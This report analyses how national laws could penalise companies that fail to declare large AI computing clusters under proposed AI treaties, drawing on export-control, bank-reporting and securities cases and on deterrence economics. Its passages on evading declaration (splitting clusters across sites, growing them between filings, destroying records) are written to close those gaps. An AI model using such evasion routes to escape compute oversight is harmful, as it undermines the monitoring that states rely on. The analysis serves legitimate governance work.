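# Penalties for companies that fail to declare computing clusters

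## How a treaty duty to declare computing clusters reaches a company

A compute cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one computing job. Companies build clusters because a single chip would take too long to train a large AI model. The biggest training jobs run for months on thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results throughout. The largest clusters cost billions of dollars and use about as much electricity as a small city, and most belong to private companies.

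Several groups of researchers have proposed international treaties to limit or supervise the most powerful AI systems, and most of these proposals rely on knowing where the chips are. Each state would keep a register of the large clusters on its territory, based mainly on declarations, the reports that operators must file with their government about the clusters they own or run. A cluster is undeclared if it is large enough to require a declaration and nobody files one.

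No treaty imposing a duty to declare computing clusters is in force in December 2026. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty founding an intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Neither step by itself puts a duty on the owner of a data centre. Evidence on how penalties would work therefore has to come from comparable regimes, such as chemical weapons law, export control and EU regulation.

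### Why the proposals start from chips

AI chips are easier to keep track of than trained models, which are files that anyone who holds them can copy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that checking a limit on AI training is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Few companies can make them, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost all of the most advanced logic chips.

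Chips that operators already own are harder to track than new ones, which can be followed from the factory, so the proposals rely on self-reporting for them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose establishing where the chips are on a starting date, for instance through operators' reports and physical inspections, and then monitoring them. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which they expect to be difficult. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that seven included a register of chip locations. They expect most existing capacity to enter such a regime through declarations when the agreement starts, with detection used only for capacity that stays hidden.

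A missing declaration can weaken both inspections and trust between states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide compliance checking into two tasks: confirming that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. Cameras, power meters and inspectors can do the first task only at sites the inspectors know about. States also have to believe each other's registers, but Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. If a company conceals a cluster for purely commercial reasons, other states could think its government is cheating.

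They also reject a voluntary scheme for this reason. Some owners would refuse to take part, and the willing ones would not trust the rest. The duty therefore has to be compulsory, which requires some consequence for breaking it.

### From the treaty to the operator

A treaty binds the states that join it. In most countries, a company cannot be fined under a treaty until the legislature passes an implementing act, the national law that turns the state's treaty obligations into duties on people and companies. The act defines which clusters must be declared, names the authority that receives declarations, and sets the filing dates and the penalty for not filing. Operators declare their clusters to that authority, which checks the declarations and compiles the register. The state then sends the register to the international body that the treaty created.

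The United States has used domestic law to apply treaties to companies before. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which, together with Department of Commerce regulations, bound American companies to the terms of the treaty banning chemical weapons. They also cite Congress's changes to the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on substances that destroy the ozone layer.

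The draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 is the most detailed text available for tracing how a treaty duty reaches a company. The institute, a research organisation, wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until somebody knows how to build it safely. Article V of the draft gives each state 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to locate its clusters, gather them into declared facilities and submit a register to an international technical body. The register must give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state must update it at least every 90 days and announce any planned transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Companies may keep their chips, but only in facilities that inspectors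 can monitor.

A government needs information from companies to compile such a register, so an appendix to the draft calls mandatory reporting a foundation of the whole effort. Every person or organisation with a cluster above the limit must declare it to the domestic authorities. The national filing deadline would have to fall well within the 120 days for officials to check declarations before passing them on. The appendix's timetable runs longer than Article V's. The authorities would register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100, but would not register the smallest until the second year.

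If a state violates the agreement, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. In the gravest cases, where there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, the draft permits sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft sets no penalty for a company that simply fails to declare its clusters, and leaves that to national law. Article IX does oblige each state to punish forbidden AI research, with penalties proportionate to the violation and large enough to deter, and to amend its laws where necessary. The article on whistleblowers covers people who report concealed chips, undeclared data centres and falsified declarations. The draft also suggests inducements for owners who come forward, such as buying their chips or subsidising their electricity.

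If each legislature sets its own fine, a multinational company has a reason to put any cluster it does not want to declare in the country with the lowest fine.

### Where the duty begins

Every version of the duty needs a declaration threshold, the amount of computing power above which an operator must declare a cluster. Scher and colleagues set it at the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their housings carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the operator has networked them to work together. A second limit, on the chips' combined memory, is meant to stop people from spreading a forbidden training job over many small clusters.

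The number 16 follows from the draft's cap on training. The draft bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s running at a realistic but optimistic efficiency would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. An owner who stays under the threshold could therefore do some unmonitored training, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

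Other proposals set higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second for a 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, and 10<sup>18</sup> for Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Department of Commerce's export control agency, proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) with a threshold of 10<sup>20</sup>. The table converts each figure into H100s, using the 989 trillion operations per second that Scher and colleagues assign to one chip, and into money, using their 2025 price. The conversions are rough, especially for the American rule, which did not specify the numerical precision for counting operations.

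| Proposal | Threshold (operations per second) | Roughly how many H100s | Rough cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 16 | $500,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>17</sup> | 100 | $3 million |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,000 | $32 million |
| BIS proposed rule | 10<sup>20</sup> | 100,000 | $3 billion |

The highest threshold is more than 6,000 times the lowest, and the choice between them determines who must declare. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them technology companies with ample resources. A threshold of half a million dollars would also cover university departments and start-ups. A legislature that chose the low threshold would need penalties that hurt a company with tens of billions of dollars in sales without ruining a laboratory that forgot to file a form.

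Researchers have worked out in some detail how one state might check another, but they have written little about what the penalties should be for a company that fails to declare its clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten find that Miotti and Aguirre both propose licences for developers, official approval before training and remote off-switches for chips. Their comparison deliberately covers only the technical side of enforcement, so it leaves out penalties. Scher and Thiergart also set enforcement aside.

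### The American duty to report clusters

The United States came close to having such a duty without a treaty. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. The order's threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and networking of 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper adds that the order, the EU's AI Act and Britain's voluntary scheme all depend on computing figures that companies report themselves.

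BIS began by sending a compulsory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most capable models. On September 11 it proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report every quarter any cluster above the threshold that they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this in writing for seven quarters in a row. The rule would also raise the networking part of the threshold to 300 gigabits per second and cover the foreign branches of American companies.

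The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted the information to make sure that these technologies were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries. It estimated that the paperwork would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. That is a very small burden for firms of that size, so a company is unlikely to leave out a cluster just to save staff time. It would do so to keep the cluster secret or to avoid any supervision that follows once the government knows about it.

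The new section of the regulations named no penalty, unlike some later bills on AI and data centres. Any sanction would have had to come from the law behind it, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. This was never tested. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the rule as collected in November 2024, when it was still a proposal. On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order, including the instruction the bureau had been carrying out.

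A later president can end a duty that rests only on an executive order. A treaty that requires a new register every 90 days for decades would therefore need legislation to support it.

### Kinds of penalty

An implementing act can punish a missing declaration in several ways, and the names for them are easy to confuse.

A civil penalty is money that a person or company must pay the state for breaking a rule, without being convicted of a crime. For example, a city might sue a restaurant owner over repeated hygiene breaches, and a judge might order the owner to pay the city a few thousand dollars, which would not give the owner a criminal record.

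An administrative penalty is a civil penalty that a government agency can impose without first going to court, subject to appeal. For example, a city issues a parking ticket, and the driver either pays or contests it. Agencies can impose these penalties quickly and often, which suits a duty to file every quarter.

A criminal penalty follows a conviction in a criminal court and can include prison as well as a fine. The prosecutor has to meet a higher standard of proof than in a civil case, and for many offences also has to show what the accused knew or intended. This is difficult when the accused is a company and the knowledge is spread among its employees.

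Whichever of these a legislature chooses, a company deciding whether to declare a cluster worth billions will care whether the penalty is large enough to make hiding the cluster unprofitable, and whether the authorities can find undeclared clusters.

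## What counts as a violation: missing declarations, false entries and missing records

An implementing act has to define violations before it can set penalties for them. An operator can break a duty to declare clusters in five ways: filing nothing, filing late, filing false information, filing incomplete information, or failing to keep the records officials would need to check a declaration. The authority needs different evidence for each, so the definitions largely determine what it can do about a company that has hidden a cluster well.

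American law has a similar duty to report foreign bank accounts, and courts have spent years interpreting it. Holding money abroad is legal, but anyone with more than $10,000 in total in foreign accounts must report them to the government every year on a form called the FBAR. The leading decision on what counts as a violation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bittner v. United States* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion described the duty as binary, so a person who fails to file a compliant report on time breaks the law, even if the failure is a single honest mistake.

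### Five ways to break the duty

To punish a company that filed nothing, the authority must prove that a cluster existed on the filing date, that its computing power was above the threshold, and that this company owned or ran it. Officials can confirm that no declaration arrived by checking their own register, but to prove the rest they must find the cluster without any information from the company.

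Lateness is much simpler to prove. The authority needs only the deadline and the filing date, because the declaration itself shows that the cluster exists. Jane Boyd, an American with 13 bank accounts in Britain, missed the deadline for her 2010 report and filed a complete and accurate one in 2012. The government accepted that the failure was not wilful but still demanded a separate penalty for each account, until an appeals court ruled that it could impose only one. A company that finds a forgotten cluster may keep quiet if a late declaration carries the same penalty as a missing one, so an act should set a lower penalty for lateness.

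A company that has 60,000 chips and declares 20,000 has filed a false declaration. The authority must prove the true number, which requires an inspection, sales records or a witness. The declaration does at least give it an address to visit and the signatory's name. If the act punishes only lies, the authority must also prove that the signatory knew the number was wrong.

In an incomplete declaration, every entry is true but something is missing. Officials can tell from the form that serial numbers are missing, but not that a cluster is. Alexandru Bittner, a Romanian-American businessman, learned in 2011 that he had to report his accounts and filed five late reports, which described his largest account and left out at least 25 others. A company that declares four clusters and omits a fifth has likewise made no false entry, but the fifth is as well hidden as if the company had filed nothing.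 The authority then has to prove the same facts as it would for a missing declaration. If an act set a lower penalty for incomplete declarations, a company could therefore reduce its penalty for hiding a cluster by declaring the others.

The authority can prove a records offence without finding an undeclared cluster. It has to prove only that the company had a duty to keep a particular record and cannot produce it.

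### How much fault the authority must prove

The act must also specify whether the company's state of mind matters. Under strict liability, a company that breaks the rule is liable however careful it was. Under a negligence standard, it is liable only if it took less care than a reasonable operator would have. A wilful violation, in the ordinary sense, is one committed knowingly and on purpose.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body has arranged certification of its destruction. A university laboratory with 14 working H100s and four broken ones would therefore have 18 chips, two above the limit. If somebody counted only the working ones, the laboratory would declare nothing. The table compares this honest miscount with a company's deliberate omission.

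| Standard | What the authority must prove about fault | Honest miscount | Deliberate omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing | Violation | Violation |
| Negligence | Less care than a reasonable operator would take | Violation only if the count was careless | Violation |
| Wilfulness | Knowledge and purpose | No violation | Violation, if the authority can prove what the company knew |

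American export control relies heavily on strict liability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations forbid acting "with intent to evade" the rules, but the separate ban on failing to meet a reporting or record-keeping requirement does not mention intent. The courts considered a similar question after the airline Iran Air caused American signal generators to be re-exported from Germany to Iran without permission. According to vLex's *Iran Air v. Kugelman*, an administrative judge dismissed the charge because the government had not shown that the airline knew it was breaking the law, but a senior Commerce Department official overruled the judge. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in the court's opinion that the airline had broken the law "unwittingly". According to an article on the legal site JD Supra, the same court later relied on that case when it rejected a challenge by the delivery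 company FedEx, and treated causing a forbidden export as a strict liability offence.

Under strict liability, the authority doesn't have to prove what anyone knew, but the laboratory would also be in violation. In export control, officials can be lenient case by case. The penalty guidelines, reproduced by CustomsMobile, let them take no action, send a warning letter, start penalty proceedings or refer the matter to prosecutors. The laboratory would probably get a warning letter, but it wouldn't be entitled to that outcome.

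The bank-account law offers more protection than that. People who had reasonable cause for a non-wilful violation, and who properly reported the amount involved, owe no penalty. The lower courts rejected Bittner's use of this defence because they found that he had not used ordinary business care in working out his obligations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against IRS on Foreign Account Reporting Penalties* (2023). In practice, this works much like a negligence standard with the burden of proof on the person who failed to file.

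A wilfulness standard protects the laboratory completely, but it could also protect a company whose managers left no trace of what they knew. American chemical weapons law treats a failure to report as a violation only if it is wilful, and some US bills on AI have separate tiers for negligent and knowing violations. A legislature that uses the word "wilful" should define it, because American courts read it more broadly in civil cases than in criminal ones. In *United States of America v. Reyes*, Judge Lewis Liman (2026) held for a federal appeals court that a wilful failure to report a foreign account includes a reckless one. In a criminal case, the government would have to show that the accused knew of the legal duty.

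Juan and Catherine Reyes had about $2 million in a Swiss account, at least three quarters of everything they owned. They paid the bank to hold back their post, never told their accountant about the account, and reported to the tax authority that they had no foreign accounts. Juan Reyes testified that an article had led him to believe that, as a Nicaraguan citizen, he did not have to report the income. The court could rule against the couple without deciding whether he believed this, because recklessness was enough. In civil law, recklessness means running an unjustifiably high risk that is either known or so obvious that the person should have known about it. Each of them owed a penalty of $420,051.

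Another appeals court applied this standard in September 2026 to Richard Rund, a businessman who had left more than a dozen accounts out of his reports. *FBAR Willfulness, Recklessness, and the Excessive Fines Defense*, from Current Federal Tax Developments, explains that it was enough that Rund clearly ought to have known of a grave risk that his reports were wrong and could very easily have checked. The government did not have to show a motive to conceal.

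This test would suit clusters well. A company with 100,000 AI chips has purchase contracts and large electricity bills, so it can easily find out what it owns. If it omitted the cluster, a court would probably call that reckless even if its managers said they didn't know about it. The laboratory could also have checked its cupboard, but it is much less obvious that a broken chip has to be declared.

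A legislature can use more than one standard. The bank-account law caps the penalty for a non-wilful violation at $10,000. For wilfully failing to report an account, the maximum is $100,000 or half the balance, whichever is greater, with adjustments for inflation. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the American tax authority, complains that penalties "expand exponentially" once officials call a failure wilful. A steep increase like this seems right for undeclared clusters, because it keeps the laboratory's fine small and still exposes the company to a penalty related to what it hid.

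### Counting violations

An act that sets a maximum penalty also needs to state what the penalty applies to. Bittner's five reports should have covered 272 accounts, counting each account once per year. The government demanded $10,000 for each, or $2.72 million. Bittner argued that he had failed to file five reports and owed at most $50,000, and the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four.

The majority reasoned that the law attaches the $10,000 to a "violation", and that a person commits a violation by failing to file a compliant report. Congress had mentioned accounts when it set the penalty for some wilful violations, so it seemed to have left them out here deliberately. The majority also thought the report was meant to alert officials to the need for further investigation, since a person with 25 or more accounts could just state how many there were. Counting by account could also make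 an honest person with many small accounts liable for more than somebody who had hidden one on purpose. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, found it more natural to treat each unreported account as a violation.

Violations involving clusters can be counted in even more units. Suppose a firm with a turnover of $50 billion hides one $4 billion cluster for 365 days and gains $400 million by doing so. If the firm spent all $4 billion on H100s at their 2025 price, the cluster has about 128,000 H100s. If a report is due every 90 days, the firm misses four. The table applies the bank-account law's $10,000 penalty to each possible unit.

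| Unit of violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 4 | $40,000 |
| Cluster, counted again in each missed report | 4 | $40,000 |
| Day | 365 | $3.65 million |
| Chip, counted once | 128,000 | $1.28 billion |

The conduct is the same in every row, but the largest penalty is 32,000 times the smallest. Only counting violations by chip produces a penalty larger than the firm's gain.

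Counting by report also means that once a company has left one cluster out of a report, leaving out nine more adds nothing to its penalty. Counting by cluster fixes that. Counting by chip makes the penalty grow with the size of what the company hid, but it is harsh on small operators. The laboratory with 18 chips would face up to $180,000, about a third of what its chips cost. A legislature could use different units for different levels of fault, as the bank-account law does. Rund's omissions were wilful, so the government counted them by account and year and found 48 violations. It could have charged $9.8 million but asked for about $2.9 million. If the omissions had been non-wilful, the government would have counted the eight yearly reports instead, and the penalty could not have exceeded roughly $80,000.

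If the law counts violations by report, an authority could try to get around this by requiring a separate report for each cluster. The government told the Supreme Court that it had the power to do something like this with bank accounts. The Congressional Research Service warns that such a change could raise new legal questions, and notes that Congress could instead amend the law to count violations by account. An implementing act for clusters should define what counts as one violation from the start.

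### Punishing missing records

All of this assumes that the authority can prove there was a cluster. Inspectors might enter a warehouse, find heavy power cables and cooling pipes but no chips, and suspect that 40,000 chips were there a month ago. If the company denies it and has no delivery notes, network diagrams or electricity bills, the inspectors may never prove that it hid a cluster, but they can prove that the records are missing.

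Securities law has offences of this kind. Since 1977, companies listed in the United States have had to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. If a company records a bribe as a consulting fee, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can act on the false entry without proving the bribe. Brokers and investment advisers must also keep copies of certain business messages between employees and hand them over on request. *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crack Down on Off-Channel Communications*, published by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, quotes the SEC describing preserved records as the main means of monitoring.

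In December 2021 the SEC began fining firms whose employees discussed business in messages that the firms did not keep, often texts on personal phones. Over the next three years or so it charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties, according to BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues*, which quotes the agency's count. In August 2024 it fined 26 firms more than $390 million in total. BCLP's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Net 26 More Settlements* puts the individual penalties at between $400,000 and $50 million. In January 2025 twelve more firms agreed to pay over $63 million in total.

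The SEC had to prove very little to collect these penalties, because failing to keep a required message was a violation whatever the message said. FX News Group's *SEC fines 26 broker-dealers and investment advisers more than $390M* reports that the firms in the August round admitted that their employees, including supervisors and senior managers, had sent messages that the law required the firms to keep. The 12 firms in the January round also admitted the facts and the violations, according to White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*.

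The objection is that this punishes paperwork, and the SEC (2026), under new leadership, now agrees. It counted 95 such actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, and said the cases had shown no direct harm to investors and brought them no benefit. It called them a misallocation of resources, driven by a bias towards bringing many cases. This is a change of policy, and no court has found that the firms did nothing wrong. It is also unsurprising that nobody identified much harm, since the messages that might have revealed it were missing. But the reversal shows how easily a new administration can disown large fines for missing records if nobody can point to a victim.

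The objection is weaker for clusters because a company that cannot show where its chips went damages other states' trust in the register, even if it did nothing else wrong. A records offence also stops managers from protecting themselves by making sure nobody keeps records.

Export control provides an example of a full set of record-keeping rules. BIS's *Part 762* requires exporters to keep contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records for five years after a transaction ends. They must keep the originals or use a copying system that logs every change, who made it and when. If BIS or any other agency asks for a record, even informally, nobody may destroy it without that agency's written permission, including after the five years end. If a company refuses to cooperate, BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it.

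The retention period should be at least as long as the time the authority has to bring a case. Otherwise a company can legally destroy the evidence while it is still liable. After the United States doubled the time limit for bringing sanctions cases from five years to ten, the Treasury extended its record-keeping period to match, according to the export software company Shipping Solutions. For clusters, the period should probably start when the operator disposes of the chips, since purchase records remain useful for as long as the hardware exists.

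A more serious problem arises when the fine for missing records is smaller than the penalty for concealment, because a guilty company then gains by destroying its files. The largest fine in the August 2024 round was $50 million. If the illustrative firm destroyed every record of its cluster and paid that much, it would still keep $350 million of its gain. A ban on destroying records after an official request doesn't help if the company has already destroyed them. American criminal law also punishes people who destroy documents to impede an investigation, but a prosecutor must prove that intent.

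Raising the records fine to the level of the concealment penalty would remove the incentive to destroy records, but a company that had merely lost a box of invoices would face the same maximum. A better remedy is to count missing records against the company on the concealment charge. The draft by Scher and colleagues already applies a similar rule to states by treating a discarded chip as working until there is a certificate of its destruction. An implementing act could extend this rule to companies. If a company bought 40,000 chips and could not account for them, the authority could presume that it still had them in an undeclared cluster unless the company proved otherwise. Destroying the files would then make the company's position worse. The authority would still need a record of the purchase from another source, such as the seller, so sellers should be required to keep records too.

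### Three hard cases

Suppose a company has three servers with eight H100s each and does not want to declare them. If they are all in one building, they are a cluster under the draft treaty, even if no cable connects them. So the company moves them to three towns, with links too slow to count under the draft, and runs separate jobs on them. No group of chips now exceeds the 16-chip threshold. The draft forbids states to split up chips to escape the definition, or to rotate them between sites to defeat monitoring, and an implementing act would have to extend these bans to companies. But the ban on splitting depends on the company's purpose, and the company will answer, perhaps truthfully, that no single site had enough electricity for all the servers.

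Higher thresholds make splitting a cluster more worthwhile. Under the American rule proposed in 2024, which started at roughly 100,000 H100s, a company could have spread 150,000 over three poorly connected sites and reported none of them. An act could avoid arguments about motive by adding up all the chips a company controls, wherever they are. It would also have to count chips held by subsidiaries. The bank-account law does this by making whoever controls the money report the account. Rund held one of his accounts through a shell company in Mauritius and still had to report it. The drawback is that cloud companies would have to declare many small groups of chips that pose no danger.

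If the duty to declare depends only on what a company has on the filing date, a cluster can grow past the threshold the next day and stay undeclared for almost 90 days without any violation. At the training speed the drafters assume, about 130 H100s could complete a run of the forbidden size in 90 days, and the company could then remove the extra chips before the next filing.

A BIS export control rule would close most of this gap. It treats every statement to the agency as continuing in effect, and whoever made the statement must notify the agency in writing as soon as they learn of anything that would lead a reasonably prudent person to conclude that a material fact has changed. A company that had declared 15 chips would therefore have to report the seventeenth without waiting for the next quarter. The rule does not cover a company that has never made a statement, so the act would also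 need a deadline that runs from the day a cluster crosses the threshold. If the act counts violations by day, the authority has to prove when the cluster crossed the threshold, and delivery records are the obvious evidence.

Operators and officials may disagree about whether networked chips form one cluster. Two halls a few kilometres apart, each with 60,000 H100s, would have exceeded the threshold of the proposed American rule only if they were counted together, which depended on whether the connection between them was faster than 300 gigabits per second. The operator might say that it had installed fast cables but set the equipment to run below that speed, and officials would reply that it could change the setting in an afternoon. If an act counts what the hardware could do, whatever its current settings, inspectors can check it. The draft treaty's rule that chips in the same place always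 count together also avoids much of the dispute, though it leaves open whether two buildings on one campus are the same place.

Some doubtful cases will remain, and the standard of fault determines who bears the risk. Under strict liability, the operator is penalized if it guesses wrong. A recklessness standard is more lenient. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a decision on which Liman relied, the Supreme Court found that an insurer had not been reckless because its reading of an unclear statute, though mistaken, was reasonable. A company with good lawyers could use this to leave a doubtful cluster out of the register for years. The act could instead require operators to declare any doubtful cluster and let them mark it as disputed, with no penalty if they turn out to be wrong.

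## How large a penalty must be to deter concealment

To deter concealment, a penalty must make hiding a cluster unprofitable. Otherwise, a company may prefer to pay the penalty rather than declare its cluster, however precisely the violation is defined. Economists have a standard way of working out how large the penalty must be.

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offence against the punishment and the chance of receiving it. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, use the same condition: a person commits a harmful act only if the gain exceeds the expected liability. For clusters, the argument has four premises:

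1. A company hides a cluster if it expects to end up richer that way than by declaring it.
2. Hiding the cluster brings the company a gain, G.
3. With probability p, the detection probability, the authority finds and punishes the violation, and the company pays a penalty, F.
4. The company judges a risk by its average cost, so a 10% chance of paying $4 billion counts the same as a certain bill for $400 million.

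Suppose a company gains G by hiding a cluster and pays a penalty F if it is caught, which happens with probability p. The company hides the cluster if G is greater than the expected penalty, p × F, so F must be at least G/p to deter it.

### The calculation for one firm

The illustrative firm gains $400 million by hiding its cluster for a year. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed $4 billion, ten times the gain. At exactly $4 billion, the firm would do equally well whether it hid the cluster or declared it. That sum equals the cost of the cluster and 8% of the firm's turnover.

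The authority might also take away the gain when it finds the cluster. The firm then keeps its $400 million only in the 90% of cases in which it escapes detection, for an average gain of $360 million. The additional penalty must be at least G(1−p)/p, or $3.6 billion. A firm that is caught loses $4 billion in total under either rule.

| Detection probability | Penalty if the firm keeps its gain | Penalty if the authority also takes the gain | First penalty as a share of turnover |
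|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 billion | $19.6 billion | 40% |
| 10% | $4 billion | $3.6 billion | 8% |
| 25% | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion | 3.2% |
| 80% | $500 million | $100 million | 1% |

Here p is the probability that a company hiding a cluster ends up paying the penalty. If an authority finds 40% of hidden clusters, proves its case in half of those and wins half of the appeals, p is only 10%. The authority may not know which row of the table applies to it. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is very uncertain what owners could achieve by actively concealing their chips.

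If the penalty F is smaller than the gain from concealment G, even certain detection will not deter a firm, because it can pay the penalty in full and still profit.

A company can also lose customers or investors when the authority exposes it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this loss in a worked example about a data protection law. The company can either spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance or risk a penalty of 2.5 billion rupees plus a reputational loss of 1 billion. With a 15% chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes, breaking the law costs 525 million rupees on average, so the company complies. It would comply at any probability above about 3%. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

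That conclusion depends on the numbers in the example, where the fine is 25 times what the company saves. For the illustrative firm, such a fine would be $10 billion. Reputational damage could still reduce the fine needed to deter concealment. If exposure cost the firm $1 billion in lost business, a $3 billion fine would deter it at a 10% chance of detection. But it is hard to predict whether an AI company's customers would care about a missing declaration.

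Hiding a cluster also costs money. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a formal model of misleading reports, includes the cost of preparing a false report in its payoffs. The model's final condition, as printed, gives this cost the wrong sign, but the payoffs imply that a smaller penalty is enough to deter a false report that costs more to prepare. If the illustrative firm had to spend $100 million on disguising its purchases and power supply, its net gain would be $300 million and the necessary penalty at 10% would fall to $3 billion.

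### What hiding a cluster is worth

The gain from concealment, G, is hard to estimate. Filing a declaration takes little staff time, so the $400 million has to come from secrecy or from uses that inspectors would have stopped. An authority can find the firm's sales in its accounts, but it has to guess what the firm would have sold had it declared the cluster. The firm knows more about this than the authority does and has an incentive to understate the gain.

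Under a treaty that limits training, the gain from concealment could be far larger. A training run at the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues would take 16 H100s two years. The illustrative firm's 128,000 chips could finish it in just over two hours, if speed rises in proportion to the number of chips. In a year they could do 4,000 times as much computation. Rivals that obeyed the treaty would have to stay below the cap, so the firm might have the world's best model to itself. If that were worth $5 billion, the penalty at a detection probability of 10% would have to be $50 billion, the firm's entire annual turnover.

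Critics of AI treaties similarly worry that states might break an agreement to get ahead in a race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) replies that good verification would make defection less valuable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. This should apply to companies too. If officials asked every developer which declared cluster had trained its latest model, a company would find it harder to sell a model trained on a hidden cluster. That would reduce G as well as raise p.

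### Gain or harm as the basis for the sum

If the gain is so uncertain, a legislature might prefer to base the penalty on the harm that concealment does to others. Polinsky and Shavell argue that this is usually better. Suppose a person gains $1,000 from a harmful act, but the court estimates the gain at $950 and sets the penalty at that amount. The person still makes $50, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty set at the court's estimate of the harm would probably exceed $1,000, and so deter the act, even if that estimate were far too low.

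They calculated how much this matters for a million people whose possible gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. If courts can misjudge both figures by up to $1, and people know the errors in advance, penalties equal to the gain reduce the total benefit to society by 32%, while penalties equal to the harm reduce it by less than 1%. Even if courts can misjudge harm by up to $25 and gain by only $1, the loss is 4% with penalties based on harm and 35% with penalties based on gain.

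This problem remains even when the probability of detection is low. If the authority estimated the illustrative firm's gain at $380 million, 5% too low, it would set the penalty at $3.8 billion, and the firm could still expect to make $20 million by hiding the cluster.

Harm is a poor basis for penalties under a reporting duty. A missing declaration injures nobody directly, but it weakens other states' trust in the register and may slightly raise the chance of a disaster. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers receive the benefits of more capable AI while catastrophic risks fall on humanity as a whole. A court could not reliably quantify one cluster's contribution to those risks. If it waited for actual harm, a company that hid a cluster without causing an accident would pay nothing, and no company could afford to compensate for a catastrophe.

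Part of the case for harm-based penalties also does not apply to concealed clusters. Harm-based penalties allow people to go ahead with acts that do more good than harm, whereas under strict liability a penalty equal to the gain would discourage those acts too. But a legislature that requires operators to declare every large cluster has already decided that it wants no concealment, so it loses nothing by deterring all of it.

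Polinsky and Shavell suggest a variant that suits this situation, in which the penalty equals the gain plus an extra amount large enough to deter the offender even if the court has underestimated the gain. If the authority added a 50% margin to the illustrative firm's $4 billion penalty, the $6 billion total would deter the firm unless its true gain was more than $600 million.

### Managers who do not pay the fine

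The managers who decide whether to declare a cluster do not pay the company's fine, although the first premise treats the company as a single person. Suppose an executive would receive a $10 million bonus if a secret training run succeeded, and would lose $20 million in future pay if the authority found the cluster and the company fired her. At a detection probability of 10%, she expects to lose $2 million, so hiding the cluster makes sense for her whether the company's fine is $4 million or $4 billion. She may also have left the company before the inspectors arrive.

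Shareholders who could lose $4 billion could plausibly make the board of a large listed company supervise its managers and reclaim bonuses from those who break the law, but the board has to know about the violation. Directors would certainly notice a $4 billion purchase, but they might not learn that it was undeclared unless someone had to confirm to them every quarter that the company had declared its clusters. Legislatures can also make managers personally liable.

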